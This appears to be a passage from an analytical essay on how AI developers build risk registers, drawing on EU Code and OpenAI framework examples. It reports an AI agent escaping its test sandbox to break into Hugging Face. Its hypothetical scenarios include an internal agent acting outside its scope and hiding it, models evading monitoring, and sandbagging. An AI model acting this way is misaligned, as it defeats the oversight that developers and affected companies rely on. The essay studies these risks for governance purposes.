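An inflated total can lead a developer to spend money on the wrong safeguard, even though it errs on the side of caution. Suppose the developer can afford either better monitoring, which would halve the risk of the break-in at the outside company, or better account screening, which would halve the hospital risk. Its register contains the capability entry and the property entry, and its managers want to reduce the total as much as possible.

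| Measure | Fall in the sum of the two entries | Fall in the actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | 1.96 points | 0.96 points |
| Better account screening | 1.46 points | 1.46 points |

The managers would choose monitoring because the break-in counts towards both entries, so any reduction in its risk is counted twice. Account screening would actually have reduced the risk by 50% more than monitoring.

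A developer can correct for overlap if it knows how large the overlap is. For two entries A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Every break-in covered by the property entry is also covered by the capability entry, so the last term is the full 2%, and the formula correctly gives 5.9% + 2% − 2% = 5.9%. With seven entries, though, the full formula needs the probability of each of the 120 possible combinations of two or more entries. It is far easier to calculate the total from only one set of entries that don't overlap.

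### Splitting an entry until it passes

Overlap makes the total risk look too large, but splitting can hide it. In the worked case, the capability entry exceeds the developer's 4% limit. If the developer replaces that entry with the three scenarios, every entry passes, even though the model, the safeguards and the criminals haven't changed.

The same trick works on much larger risks. If a developer faced a 40% chance of a serious incident each year, it could divide that risk into 13 equal and independent entries of about 3.9% each, and all of them would pass. A limit for each entry puts no limit on the total unless something also limits the number of entries:

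| Entries, each exactly at 4% | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 33.5% |
| 25 | 64.0% |

Splitting an entry is often good practice because it shows who should own each part and which mitigations apply. The problem comes from applying the old limit to the new, smaller entries, which people can do without being dishonest.

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together the ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering.

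Suppose a brake fault would be deadly and impossible to control on wet roads, and that cars spend 12% of their driving time on them. A situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time normally goes in the highest exposure class, so the brakes need level D. If the engineers instead list wet motorways, wet country roads and wet town streets separately, at 4% each, all three go in the next class down and the requirement falls to level C. If they divide each of those into ten equal parts, every situation is below 1% and the requirement falls to level B, even though the brakes are just as dangerous as before.

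Part 3 of the standard, which covers hazard analysis, warns that a very detailed list of situations can lower the exposure classes and so inappropriately lower the safety level. Engineers must make sure their level of detail doesn't do this, and they can merge similar situations to avoid it. The standard also notes that detail has benefits, since it is easier to judge how bad an accident would be on a wet motorway than on wet roads in general.

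The warning applies to an AI developer's register too, but it works only if someone notices that a list has become too detailed. A more dependable solution is to give each part of a split entry only part of the limit. If the 4% limit applied to the total, the developer could allow 2% for the hospital, 0.7% for the power grid and 1.3% for the outside company. Anyone who then split the hospital entry by country would have to divide the 2% among the countries, so the split would not increase the total risk allowed. Warg and colleagues divide their limits for collisions in the same way.

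Kaplan and Garrick's work suggests another solution, which is to put the limit on what they call the risk curve. The analyst lists the scenarios in order of damage and then works out the chance of at least a given amount of damage. Suppose that the break-in at the outside company would cost $20 million, the hospital attack $100 million and the power grid attack $2 billion:

| Loss of at least | Scenarios included | Chance in the year |
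|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Power grid | 1.0% |
| $100 million | Power grid, hospital | 3.97% |
| $20 million | Power grid, hospital, outside company | 5.9% |

If the developer split the hospital entry into five country entries at 0.6% each, the middle row would stay at about 4%, because the curve depends on the size of the losses and not on how many entries they come from. The curve also separates rare disasters from smaller, more frequent losses, which a single total can't do. But the developer needs to estimate the damage for every scenario, and for attacks that have never happened, those estimates may be worse than the probabilities.

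### When people judge the parts and the whole

The calculations so far assume that the ratings of the parts are consistent with the rating of the whole. But many ratings are judgements, and people tend to assign a higher total probability to the parts than to the whole.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for this in 1994, which they called support theory. In one of their experiments, they asked Stanford undergraduates to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to a particular cause. The average answers were:

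| Category | Estimates for the parts | Sum of the parts | Estimate for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other natural causes 33% | 73% | 58% |
| Unnatural causes | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other unnatural causes 11% | 53% | 32% |

Each set of parts covers exactly the same deaths as the whole, so the last two columns should match.

According to the theory, people attach a probability to a *description* of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

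P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting "natural causes" into heart disease, cancer and the rest tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they might have overlooked and makes the listed ones more vivid. Suppose "a serious incident this year" has a support of 6 and "no serious incident" has 94, for a probability of 6%. If naming three kinds of incident raised their combined support to 8 without anyone learning anything new, the probability would rise to 8 ÷ 102, or 7.8%.

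Splitting an entry can therefore raise people's estimate of the total risk while lowering the rating of every entry. Suppose the developer's staff rate the capability entry at 5.9%, and splitting inflates their estimates by a factor of 1.26, as it did for natural causes. They would then rate the hospital at about 3.7%, the power grid at 1.2% and the outside company at 2.5%. Their estimate of the total would rise to 7.4%, but every entry would now be within the 4% limit. With the factor of 1.66 from the unnatural causes, the hospital would be rated at 4.9% and exceed the limit.

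It isn't clear which of the two judgements a developer should trust. Natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths in the United States and unnatural causes for less than 10%, so the students who judged the parts were more accurate about natural causes but less accurate about unnatural ones. The effect can also reverse. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a category a lower probability when its description listed unusual examples, such as uncommon fatal diseases followed by "any other disease", than when it listed none. An entry for "cyberattacks, such as attacks on satellites" might get too low a rating for the same reason.

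The best protection is probably to ask one group to rate the whole risk and another to rate its parts. If the ratings differ, the groups can discuss which incidents one forgot or the other exaggerated. The effect may be weaker among security staff with incident records than among undergraduates guessing about causes of death. Calculating a rating from explicit steps should also reduce the effect, although each step still requires judgement.

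### The EU Code's test of overall risk

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognises that risks may be acceptable individually but not together. It requires a developer to decide whether each systemic risk it has identified is acceptable, and also whether the "overall systemic risk" from the model is. The developer must define tiers for the individual risks, mostly in terms of capabilities, describe and justify how it uses these tiers to reach both decisions, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If it decides that the risks are not acceptable, it must add mitigations and reassess the risks.

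The Code gives no method for combining the individual risks into an overall risk. Capability tiers are a poor starting point, since nobody can add a tier for hacking to a tier for biology. The Code also lets developers state their risk estimates in words, and "moderate" plus "moderate" has no definite sum. A developer could therefore argue that the overall risk is acceptable simply because each individual risk is. The three scenarios passed on this reasoning, and a regulator shouldn't accept it without further support.

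One reason to leave the method open is that most estimates in this field are rough, and a compulsory formula might make the total look more reliable than it is. But a developer can pass or fail the test depending on how it divides risks into entries, and the Code also leaves much of that choice to the developer. It requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail.

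Entries can overlap here too. Suppose all three scenarios in the worked case were serious enough to count as systemic. The hospital and power grid attacks would come under the Code's category for cyberattacks. The break-in by the developer's own agent would come under loss of control, but it is also a cyberattack. If the developer recorded it under both, the cyberattack entry would be 5.9% and the loss of control entry 2%, which again add up to 7.9%.

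Some tools do produce a total, such as the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues, which automatically combines the estimates for all the risks assessed into a report card. Assessors using their method look for hazards from several directions, including a system's capabilities, its affordances and the areas of life it could affect. This should help them miss less, but they could also reach the same scenario from two directions, and would have to remove the duplicate before adding up the risks. Broad bands also make the total imprecise. Ten independent entries that each have a risk between 0.1% and 1% have a combined risk of about 1% to 9.6%, which can put the total in the band above.

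A developer that doesn't know how its scenarios are related can still give a range for the total risk. In the worked case, the chance of at least one incident can't be lower than 3%, the largest rating, or higher than 6%, the sum of the ratings. It would be 3% if the other two incidents happened only in years with a hospital attack, and 6% if no two incidents ever happened in the same year. If the developer's 4% limit applied to the total, the staff couldn't tell from this range whether the model passed, and they would have to defend their assumption that the scenarios are independent.

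Paté-Cornell warns that assuming independence may greatly understate the chance of failure, and gives the example of three storms that converged off the coast of Maine and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another. For an AI model, a jump in hacking skill or the failure of a shared mitigation could likewise raise several risks at once. Suppose that in one year out of ten all three risks are four times their average, and that in the other nine they are a third below it. The average ratings are still 3%, 1% and 2%, and the chance of at least one incident falls only from 5.9% to 5.8%. But the chance of two or more in the same year roughly doubles, from 0.11% to 0.21%. A developer that reports only the chance of at least one incident would miss this increase, even though its staff would find it hardest to cope in a year with several serious incidents.

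## How risks are left out

The totals so far cover only the three scenarios the staff in the worked case thought of. Suppose a fourth event is also possible. An ordinary customer, a company that processes card payments, uses the model through the public service as an agent to manage its servers. The agent misreads an instruction, deletes a database that is still in use, and reports what it has done. Shops can't take cards for two days. Nobody dies, but many businesses lose money.

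If such an outage has a 5% chance a year and is independent of the other events, the chance of at least one of the four is

1 − (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 10.6%

The outage would be the most likely of the four events and the only one that would exceed the developer's 4% limit by itself, but it is missing from the register.

### The typical gap of each unit

The scenario entries miss the outage because the staff looked for people who might want to attack someone, then added the developer's own agent, and the customer is neither. A scenario can describe an accident, but someone who starts from a list of hostile actors is unlikely to write one that does.

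The capability entry doesn't cover this outage because an agent with valid permissions needs no hacking skill to delete a database. Capability thresholds take effect when a model gets better at something dangerous, but the outage happens because the model isn't quite good enough at routine work. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but customers would probably trust it with more servers, so the risk wouldn't necessarily fall.

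The property entry doesn't apply either, because the customer had authorised the agent to manage the servers and the agent hid nothing. An entry for carelessness with irreversible actions would fit, but the register doesn't have one.

The entry for economic loss includes the outage, since its definition covers all economic loss. But the staff calculated its rating from three other scenarios, so the register shows 5.9% when the correct figure is 10.6%. Even if someone corrected the number, the entry's owner couldn't tell from it what to fix.

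| Unit | Where people start looking | What they tend to miss | The outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Dangerous things the model can do | Mistakes, and harms that take little skill | Missing |
| Harm type | Outcomes to prevent | Causes nobody has listed | Included in the definition but not in the rating |
| Threat scenario | Attackers and their methods | Accidents, and methods nobody has imagined | Missing |
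| Property | Ways the model might misbehave | Honest errors, and harm from following instructions | Missing |

None of the developer's four mitigations would help. The request is normal maintenance from a genuine customer, so neither the request classifier nor account screening would flag it. Weight security is irrelevant, and the monitoring covers only the developer's internal agents. Requiring agents to ask for confirmation before deleting anything might prevent the outage, but nobody would propose that while reviewing the existing entries.

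### Missing branches on a fault tree

Even an experienced reader may not notice such a large gap. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a chapter on how people perceive risk, summarised the results.

The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each cause. One group saw a full fault tree with six main causes. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six removed. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the researchers warned students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

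The average estimates, as percentages, were:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
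| Consistent answer for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

If the students had allowed for the missing causes, their estimates for "all other problems" would have matched the last row. Those who saw the first short tree moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "all other problems", and those who saw the second moved a little over a quarter. Both groups assigned the rest to the causes they could see.

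In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower estimate of the chance of any starting failure than people who saw the full tree. Leaving out a branch therefore lowered their estimate of the total risk, whereas splitting a category into parts tends to raise it.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did better than the students but still missed a lot. Based on the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, the 16 who saw the first short tree should have put 44.1% under "all other problems", but they put 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved 16% on the same tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the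 subject were less biased, but they didn't fully correct for the missing branches either.

It was reasonable for the students to assume that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. A board makes the same assumption when it reads a risk register, and the assumption is just as unsafe.

The result is a warning about the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick suggest for completing a list of scenarios. If the staff in the worked case added an "other" row to the three scenarios, they should rate it at 5% to cover the outage. That is about 45% of the sum of the four ratings, close to the consistent answer of 46.8% for the first short tree. If they gave "other" 14% of the sum, as the students did, they would rate it at about 1%. The register would look complete, and the row would be well within the 4% limit.

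An "other" row is still worth having if its rating has some basis. The developer could count how many of its past incidents and near misses didn't fit any entry in the register at the time. If four out of ten didn't fit, a rating of 1% for everything unlisted would be hard to defend.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's framework

Developers also leave risks out on purpose. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first (beta) version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each category had a scale of risk from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Tracked Categories in version 2, published in April 2025.

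OpenAI's explanation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, begins with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec prohibits people from using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views, and OpenAI says it builds in safeguards to support the rule. The risk therefore moved from a framework about what models can do to rules about how people may use them.

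Version 2 also introduced the five criteria for Tracked Categories. A capability is excluded if it fails any one of them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI doesn't explain why the categories it leaves out fail the criteria.

Severity would probably be the hardest requirement for persuasion to meet, because OpenAI sets such a high bar for severe harm. Persuasion might also fail the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Some would add that propaganda is not new.

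A register should record which criterion an excluded risk failed, so that readers can tell when to reconsider the decision. For example, a good new test would be grounds for restoring persuasion if it was excluded because nobody could measure it well, but not if it was excluded because the harm is too gradual.

Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators, or dealing with it through existing measures. Thezvi objected more strongly, because persuasion didn't even become a Research Category. He had considered its inclusion one of the strengths of the first version of OpenAI's framework, and its absence from other companies' frameworks an important omission.

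There is a reasonable case for the move, because a framework built around sudden, enormous harms isn't a good place to manage gradual ones. Meta also leaves those to other processes. But a usage rule is weaker than a Tracked Category, which requires more safeguards as models cross its thresholds. A ban on political manipulation stays the same however persuasive the next model is.

Persuasion can also contribute to harms that are still on the list. In the worked case, criminals might get into the hospital's systems by talking an employee into revealing a password. A ban on manipulating political views wouldn't cover that, and tests of the model's ability to exploit software flaws wouldn't measure it.

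Unlike OpenAI's framework, the EU's code of practice treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Google DeepMind's framework now covers it too. A company that follows both the code and a framework like OpenAI's would therefore need an entry for manipulation, even though that framework doesn't call for one.

The 2025 revision also narrowed the framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions with additional training for a particular purpose. Fortune reported that he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. A register that covers only the original model also leaves out fine-tuned versions, even if its list of risks is complete.

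### What twelve companies' frameworks leave out

Unexplained exclusions are common across the industry. In its December 2025 assessment, SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria derived from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. The assessors scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with quotations and reasons. One researcher first assessed most of the criteria, and another assessed those on governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

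Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are the results for identifying risks:

| What the assessors looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk identification overall | 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%; OpenAI highest |
| Coverage of known risks | OpenAI highest at 63%, then Google DeepMind at 43% |
| Reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
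| A process for finding new kinds of risk | All twelve companies between 0% and 10% |
| Risk modelling (working out how a risk leads to harm) | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the others 4% to 29% |

The fourth row is the most worrying for anyone who keeps a register, because no company describes a process intended to find risk categories that aren't on its list. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones. The first version of OpenAI's framework did mention a process for identifying "unknown unknowns".

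OpenAI has the highest score for covering known risks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits it for dividing autonomy into subcategories such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. The paper describes these subcategories as tracked, but OpenAI lists them as Research Categories. Naming a risk is better than omitting it, but a reader of the score could easily think that OpenAI manages all the risks it names in the same way.

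Risk modelling can fill gaps only if it happens early enough. OpenAI mentions threat modelling as a way to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, after it has already chosen its categories. At that stage, threat modelling could reveal a new kind of cyberattack, but it is unlikely to reveal that a whole category is missing. OpenAI also considers how harm might happen earlier, because its "plausible" criterion requires a causal pathway before a capability can become a Tracked Category. But OpenAI can apply this criterion only to capabilities that somebody has already proposed.

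Meta publishes a threat scenario for each of its outcomes and scored 75% for its plans to add newly discovered risks to its assessments. But the assessors warn that its process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that helped with half the steps might not trigger the process, and the accidental outage in the worked case would not trigger it either.

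Cohere scored lowest overall but gave one of the clearest reasons for excluding risks. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it considers the research on them methodologically immature and often lacking clear threat models. Outsiders can at least dispute this reasoning. But research on any new risk is immature at first, so a company that applied this rule consistently would always add new risks late.

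The scores measure what companies put in their frameworks, so a company could have a better process internally than its document suggests, or fail to follow the process it describes. SaferAI's researchers created the benchmark, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions that SaferAI assessed. The low scores for finding new risks are still informative, because the problem would be an illusion only if all twelve companies had undisclosed processes.

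### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an AI agent that had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI then found that the agent had been running on a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it hadn't released. OpenAI was testing the models internally on a benchmark. For the test, it had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber requests.

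Each unit would have covered part of this. A capability register would have had the right entry, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already at OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. But most of the safeguards for a High model are required before deployment, and OpenAI wasn't deploying these models. The guidelines on large-scale internal use might have applied, but someone would have had to decide whether a test counted as use.

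*An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, a commentary from the US think tank AEI, describes a break-in that a harm entry for losses to other companies would have included but an entry limited to catastrophes would have left out. Laws with similar limits have the same gap. The commentary argues that the break-in wouldn't have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

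A list of hostile actors would have missed it. The worked case has a closely similar scenario, in which the developer's own agent breaks into an outside company, but that scenario starts with an employee giving the agent ordinary work. The property entry also comes close, but it requires the model both to act outside its authorised scope and to conceal it. Read strictly, that would exclude an agent that broke in without hiding anything, so the entry would have been more useful with "or" in place of "and".

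The rating could have been wrong even if the description fitted. The 2% risk for the outside company in the worked case covers only the agent's ordinary tasks. Suppose the developer also runs 2,000 hacking tests a year with refusals reduced, and one test in 50,000 ends in a break-in. The tests alone would carry a risk of about 3.9%, bringing the combined risk to about 5.8%, well over the limit.

A register normally lists evaluations as evidence about a risk, but here the evaluation was a source of the risk. Testing a model that rarely refuses is a good way to measure its capability, but it also means running a dangerous model without one of its main safeguards. A developer should therefore have an entry for its own testing. The entry should list mitigations, such as isolated networks, and name an owner who can stop a test.

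In August, OpenAI wrote that the incident and the preliminary finding about Astra highlighted the growing risks of more capable systems, including the risks of developing and testing them internally. It said both made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. This would extend protection during development, when the framework requires much less for a High model than for a Critical one.

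The framework's commitment to pause also depends on capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links that commitment to Astra's cyber rating, and an actual attack on another company doesn't trigger it by itself. OpenAI told reporters that the incident had shown how urgent its new safeguards were, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. Axios reports that OpenAI described the safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve.

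OpenAI did promise to take its findings to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group under the framework. Besides correcting the rating of an existing entry, the reviewers could ask which existing entry would have covered the break-in the day before it happened, and add a new one if they can't agree. SaferAI found that no company scored above 10% for feeding red-teaming results back into its risk models, and a test that ends in a real break-in is an unusually clear result.

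## Registers that link several units

No single unit of entry would have fully covered the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer can instead keep a separate table for each unit and link the tables. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already requires developers that sign it to have most parts of such a register.

### The layers of the EU Code

The Code starts from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are close to harm types, though very broad, and the Code allows for some overlap. A developer uses them to list the risks its model might pose, then decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

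Every developer's list includes four systemic risks regardless of this analysis: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code also lists sources of the risks: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors, such as the number of users and how easily someone could steal the model. Some sources, such as deception, contribute to several risks. The list could have helped the developer in the worked case think of the payment outage, because it includes unreliable performance, access to tools and the level of human oversight. But the outage might not count as a systemic risk, since a much weaker model can also delete a database. The developer would still need to include the outage in its own register.

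| Layer | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Five types, with examples | Which risks of these types are systemic |
| Specified systemic risks | Four that every developer must assess | How to break them down |
| Sources | 37 examples | Which ones matter for its model |
| Scenarios | Every systemic risk must have them | How many to write, and in how much detail |
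| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one that the model hasn't reached | Where each tier begins |

Measure 2.2 covers scenarios in a single sentence, which requires them to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. One developer could write a single scenario for each of the four specified risks while another wrote 180, and both could claim to comply.

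This freedom affects other duties in the Code. Testers must get at least as much out of a model as the malicious actors relevant to the scenario could, so a developer that describes only amateur attackers sets its testers an easier task than one that describes a state attacker. A developer can also skip independent external evaluations if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, it must foresee no "materially different" scenario for the new model. If the old scenario was "criminals attack a company", hardly any new attack would be materially different. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, so vague scenarios alone wouldn't be enough to qualify. Regulators should ask developers to justify the detail they chose, since any fixed number of scenarios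 would be arbitrary.

A developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but it must define the tiers by capability, which makes capability a unit again. It may add propensities or risk estimates to the definition. For systemic risks outside the four specified ones, it can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must also describe the mitigations each tier would require. These mitigations are therefore tied to a level of capability, and the developer has to work out for itself which scenarios they affect.

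### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI organises its Preparedness Framework by capability and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, by systemic risk. The second document explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's SB 53, and serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. Its four categories are the Code's four specified risks, and three of them have three tiers each.

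| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber offence, in nearly the same words |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN, in nearly the same words |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Part of the CBRN category, but not mentioned in any tier |
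| AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds, based on the effect on research | A possible cause of loss of control, but not mentioned in any tier |
| Long autonomous work | Research Category | Part of the tiers for loss of control |
| Replication | Research Category | Partly covered by an example in Tier 3 for loss of control (acquiring resources) |
| Sandbagging | Research Category | An example in Tier 1 for loss of control |
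| Undermining safeguards | Research Category | Part of Tiers 2 and 3 for loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Left out | A category without tiers |
| Capabilities below High | No level | Tier 1 |

Manipulation is the only whole category that appears in just one of the documents, and it is missing from the Preparedness Framework. Only the Preparedness Framework measures self-improvement by how much the model speeds up research, and only it assigns specific safeguards to each threshold.

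The two documents also define severe harm very differently. The Preparedness Framework counts casualties in thousands and losses in hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the newer document includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the newer document's upper tiers for cyber and biological threats are almost the same as the Framework's thresholds. Helping someone kill 50 people presumably takes a less capable model than helping them kill thousands, so tiers derived from the lower bar would probably start at a lower capability. OpenAI seems to have reused its existing thresholds instead. This avoids testing everything twice, but it leaves a wide range of capability in Tier 1, which for cyber offence extends to material technical help with real attacks that use known methods.

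The missing tiers for manipulation are harder to defend, because the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, though, so the full version may contain more. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. But a company can use both, since a tier could determine when the monitoring has to improve. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as thezvi quotes it, also set a threshold for persuasion, rating it Critical if a model could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs.

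Some categories in one document correspond to several in the other. The cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework covers both malicious users and a model that acts without authorisation. The Frontier Governance Framework would put malicious users under cyber offence and a model that evades its developer's controls under loss of control. OpenAI also warns that a model with High cyber capability that can work autonomously for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. A register organised only by systemic risk could easily miss that connection between cyber capability and the other risks.

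GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating would also put it in Tier 3 for cyber offence, because the definitions match. That may change, since OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI changes the Critical threshold without updating Tier 3, the same test result could lead to different conclusions in the two documents.

OpenAI added a record organised by model behaviour in September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, and it came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI now has public records organised by capability, systemic risk and behaviour, but the two frameworks contain no table linking their entries.

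### A linked register for the worked case

The developer in the worked case could keep five tables, for scenarios, capabilities, properties, harms and mitigations. The staff enter a probability of harm only in the scenario table, which also contains most of the links:

| Scenario | Chance in the year | Capabilities | Properties | Harms | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 3% | Exploits software flaws | – | Deaths, economic loss | Request classifier, account screening |
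| Power grid | 1% | Exploits software flaws | – | Deaths, economic loss | Weight security |
| Outside company | 2% | Exploits software flaws, works unattended | Acts outside its scope and conceals it | Economic loss | Monitoring of internal agents |
| Causes not listed | 1.5% | Unknown | Unknown | Deaths, economic loss | None credited |

Suppose one in five of the developer's past incidents and near misses didn't fit any listed scenario. The staff would then rate the last line at 1.5%, a fifth of the sum of all four ratings. They don't know what harm an unlisted event would cause, so they cautiously assume it would cause both kinds.

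The other four tables record evidence, limits and owners. Combined into one for easier reading, they might contain:

| Table | Line | What the line records | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Exploits software flaws | Score of 60% on the hacking test | Testing team |
| Capabilities | Works unattended | Length of the tasks it can finish | Testing team |
| Properties | Acts outside its scope and conceals it | Results of behaviour tests, and incidents that monitoring has caught | Alignment team |
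| Harms | Deaths | Expected number of people, and the limit | Chief risk officer |
| Harms | Economic loss | Expected amount, and the limit | Chief risk officer |
| Mitigations | Request classifier | Share of test attacks it blocks | Product team |
| Mitigations | Account screening | Share of false identities it catches | Product team |
| Mitigations | Weight security | Result of the latest practice theft | Security team |
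| Mitigations | Monitoring of internal agents | Share of planted misbehaviour it catches | Security team |

With links, the developer no longer has to choose whether the break-in at the outside company belongs under hacking or unattended work, because the scenario can link to both. The property can also link to the break-in scenario as a cause of harm and to the hacking test as a reason to doubt the score. If testers found new signs of concealment, the staff would know to review every scenario whose rating depends on that test.

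A spreadsheet can calculate the total for any line from the scenarios linked to it. The deaths line is linked to the hospital, the power grid and the unlisted causes, so its total is 1 − (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.985), or about 5.4%. Each scenario counts only once within a total, but totals for different lines overlap, so adding them together would count some scenarios more than once.

The developer should also apply its 4% limit to the chance of any incident, so that splitting a scenario can't help the model pass. That chance is 7.3%, so by that standard the model already needs better mitigations.

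Suppose the testers give the model better tools, and its score on the hacking test rises from 60% to 70%. They enter the new score once, in the capability table, and the links show which three scenarios to review.

- For the hospital, the staff raise the chance that criminals with the model's help can break in from 30% to 40%. Using the same steps as before, the risk rises to just under 4%, which they record as 4%.
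- For the power grid, they keep the chance of theft at 2% but raise the chance of a successful attack afterwards from 50% to 60%, which gives 1.2%.
- For the outside company, they leave the rating at 2%. They think the agent was already skilled enough to break in, and the test shows nothing about how often it would try.

Staff can use the link to see which ratings to reconsider, but they still have to decide how much to change each one. A formula that raised every linked scenario's rating by the same proportion would have been wrong for at least one of them.

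The security team then discovers that a software update has switched off monitoring for half of the internal agents. The mitigation links only to the outside company. If monitoring normally stops three break-ins out of four, agents without it are four times as risky. With half the agents unmonitored for a whole year, the risk for the year would be 5%, the average of 2% with monitoring and 8% without. If the team restored monitoring after a month, it would be about 2.25%.

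The failure also affects the evidence for the property, because the property's line in the register includes incidents that monitoring has caught. A drop in recorded incidents during the failure wouldn't be a sign of better behaviour.

The totals change as follows, with the last column assuming that monitoring stays off for the year:

| Total for | At first | After the new test | After monitoring also fails |
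|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5.4% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Economic loss (same as any incident) | 7.3% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Exploits software flaws | 5.9% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Acts outside its scope and conceals it | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The staff changed only three ratings to produce this table. In a register that rated each unit separately, the owners of the harm, capability and property entries would each have had to hear about the test and the failure and correct their own ratings.

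### When to split and when to merge

A linked register still needs a rule for how finely to divide the scenarios. Three rules cover most cases:

- Split a scenario if its parts have different mitigations, evidence or owners.
- Merge scenarios that differ in none of these.
- Always keep a scored line for causes that aren't listed.

These go further than the railway rule, which divides hazards by where safety measures act. The five hospital entries for different countries should be merged back into one, because the same classifier covers all of them and a test of it applies equally to each.

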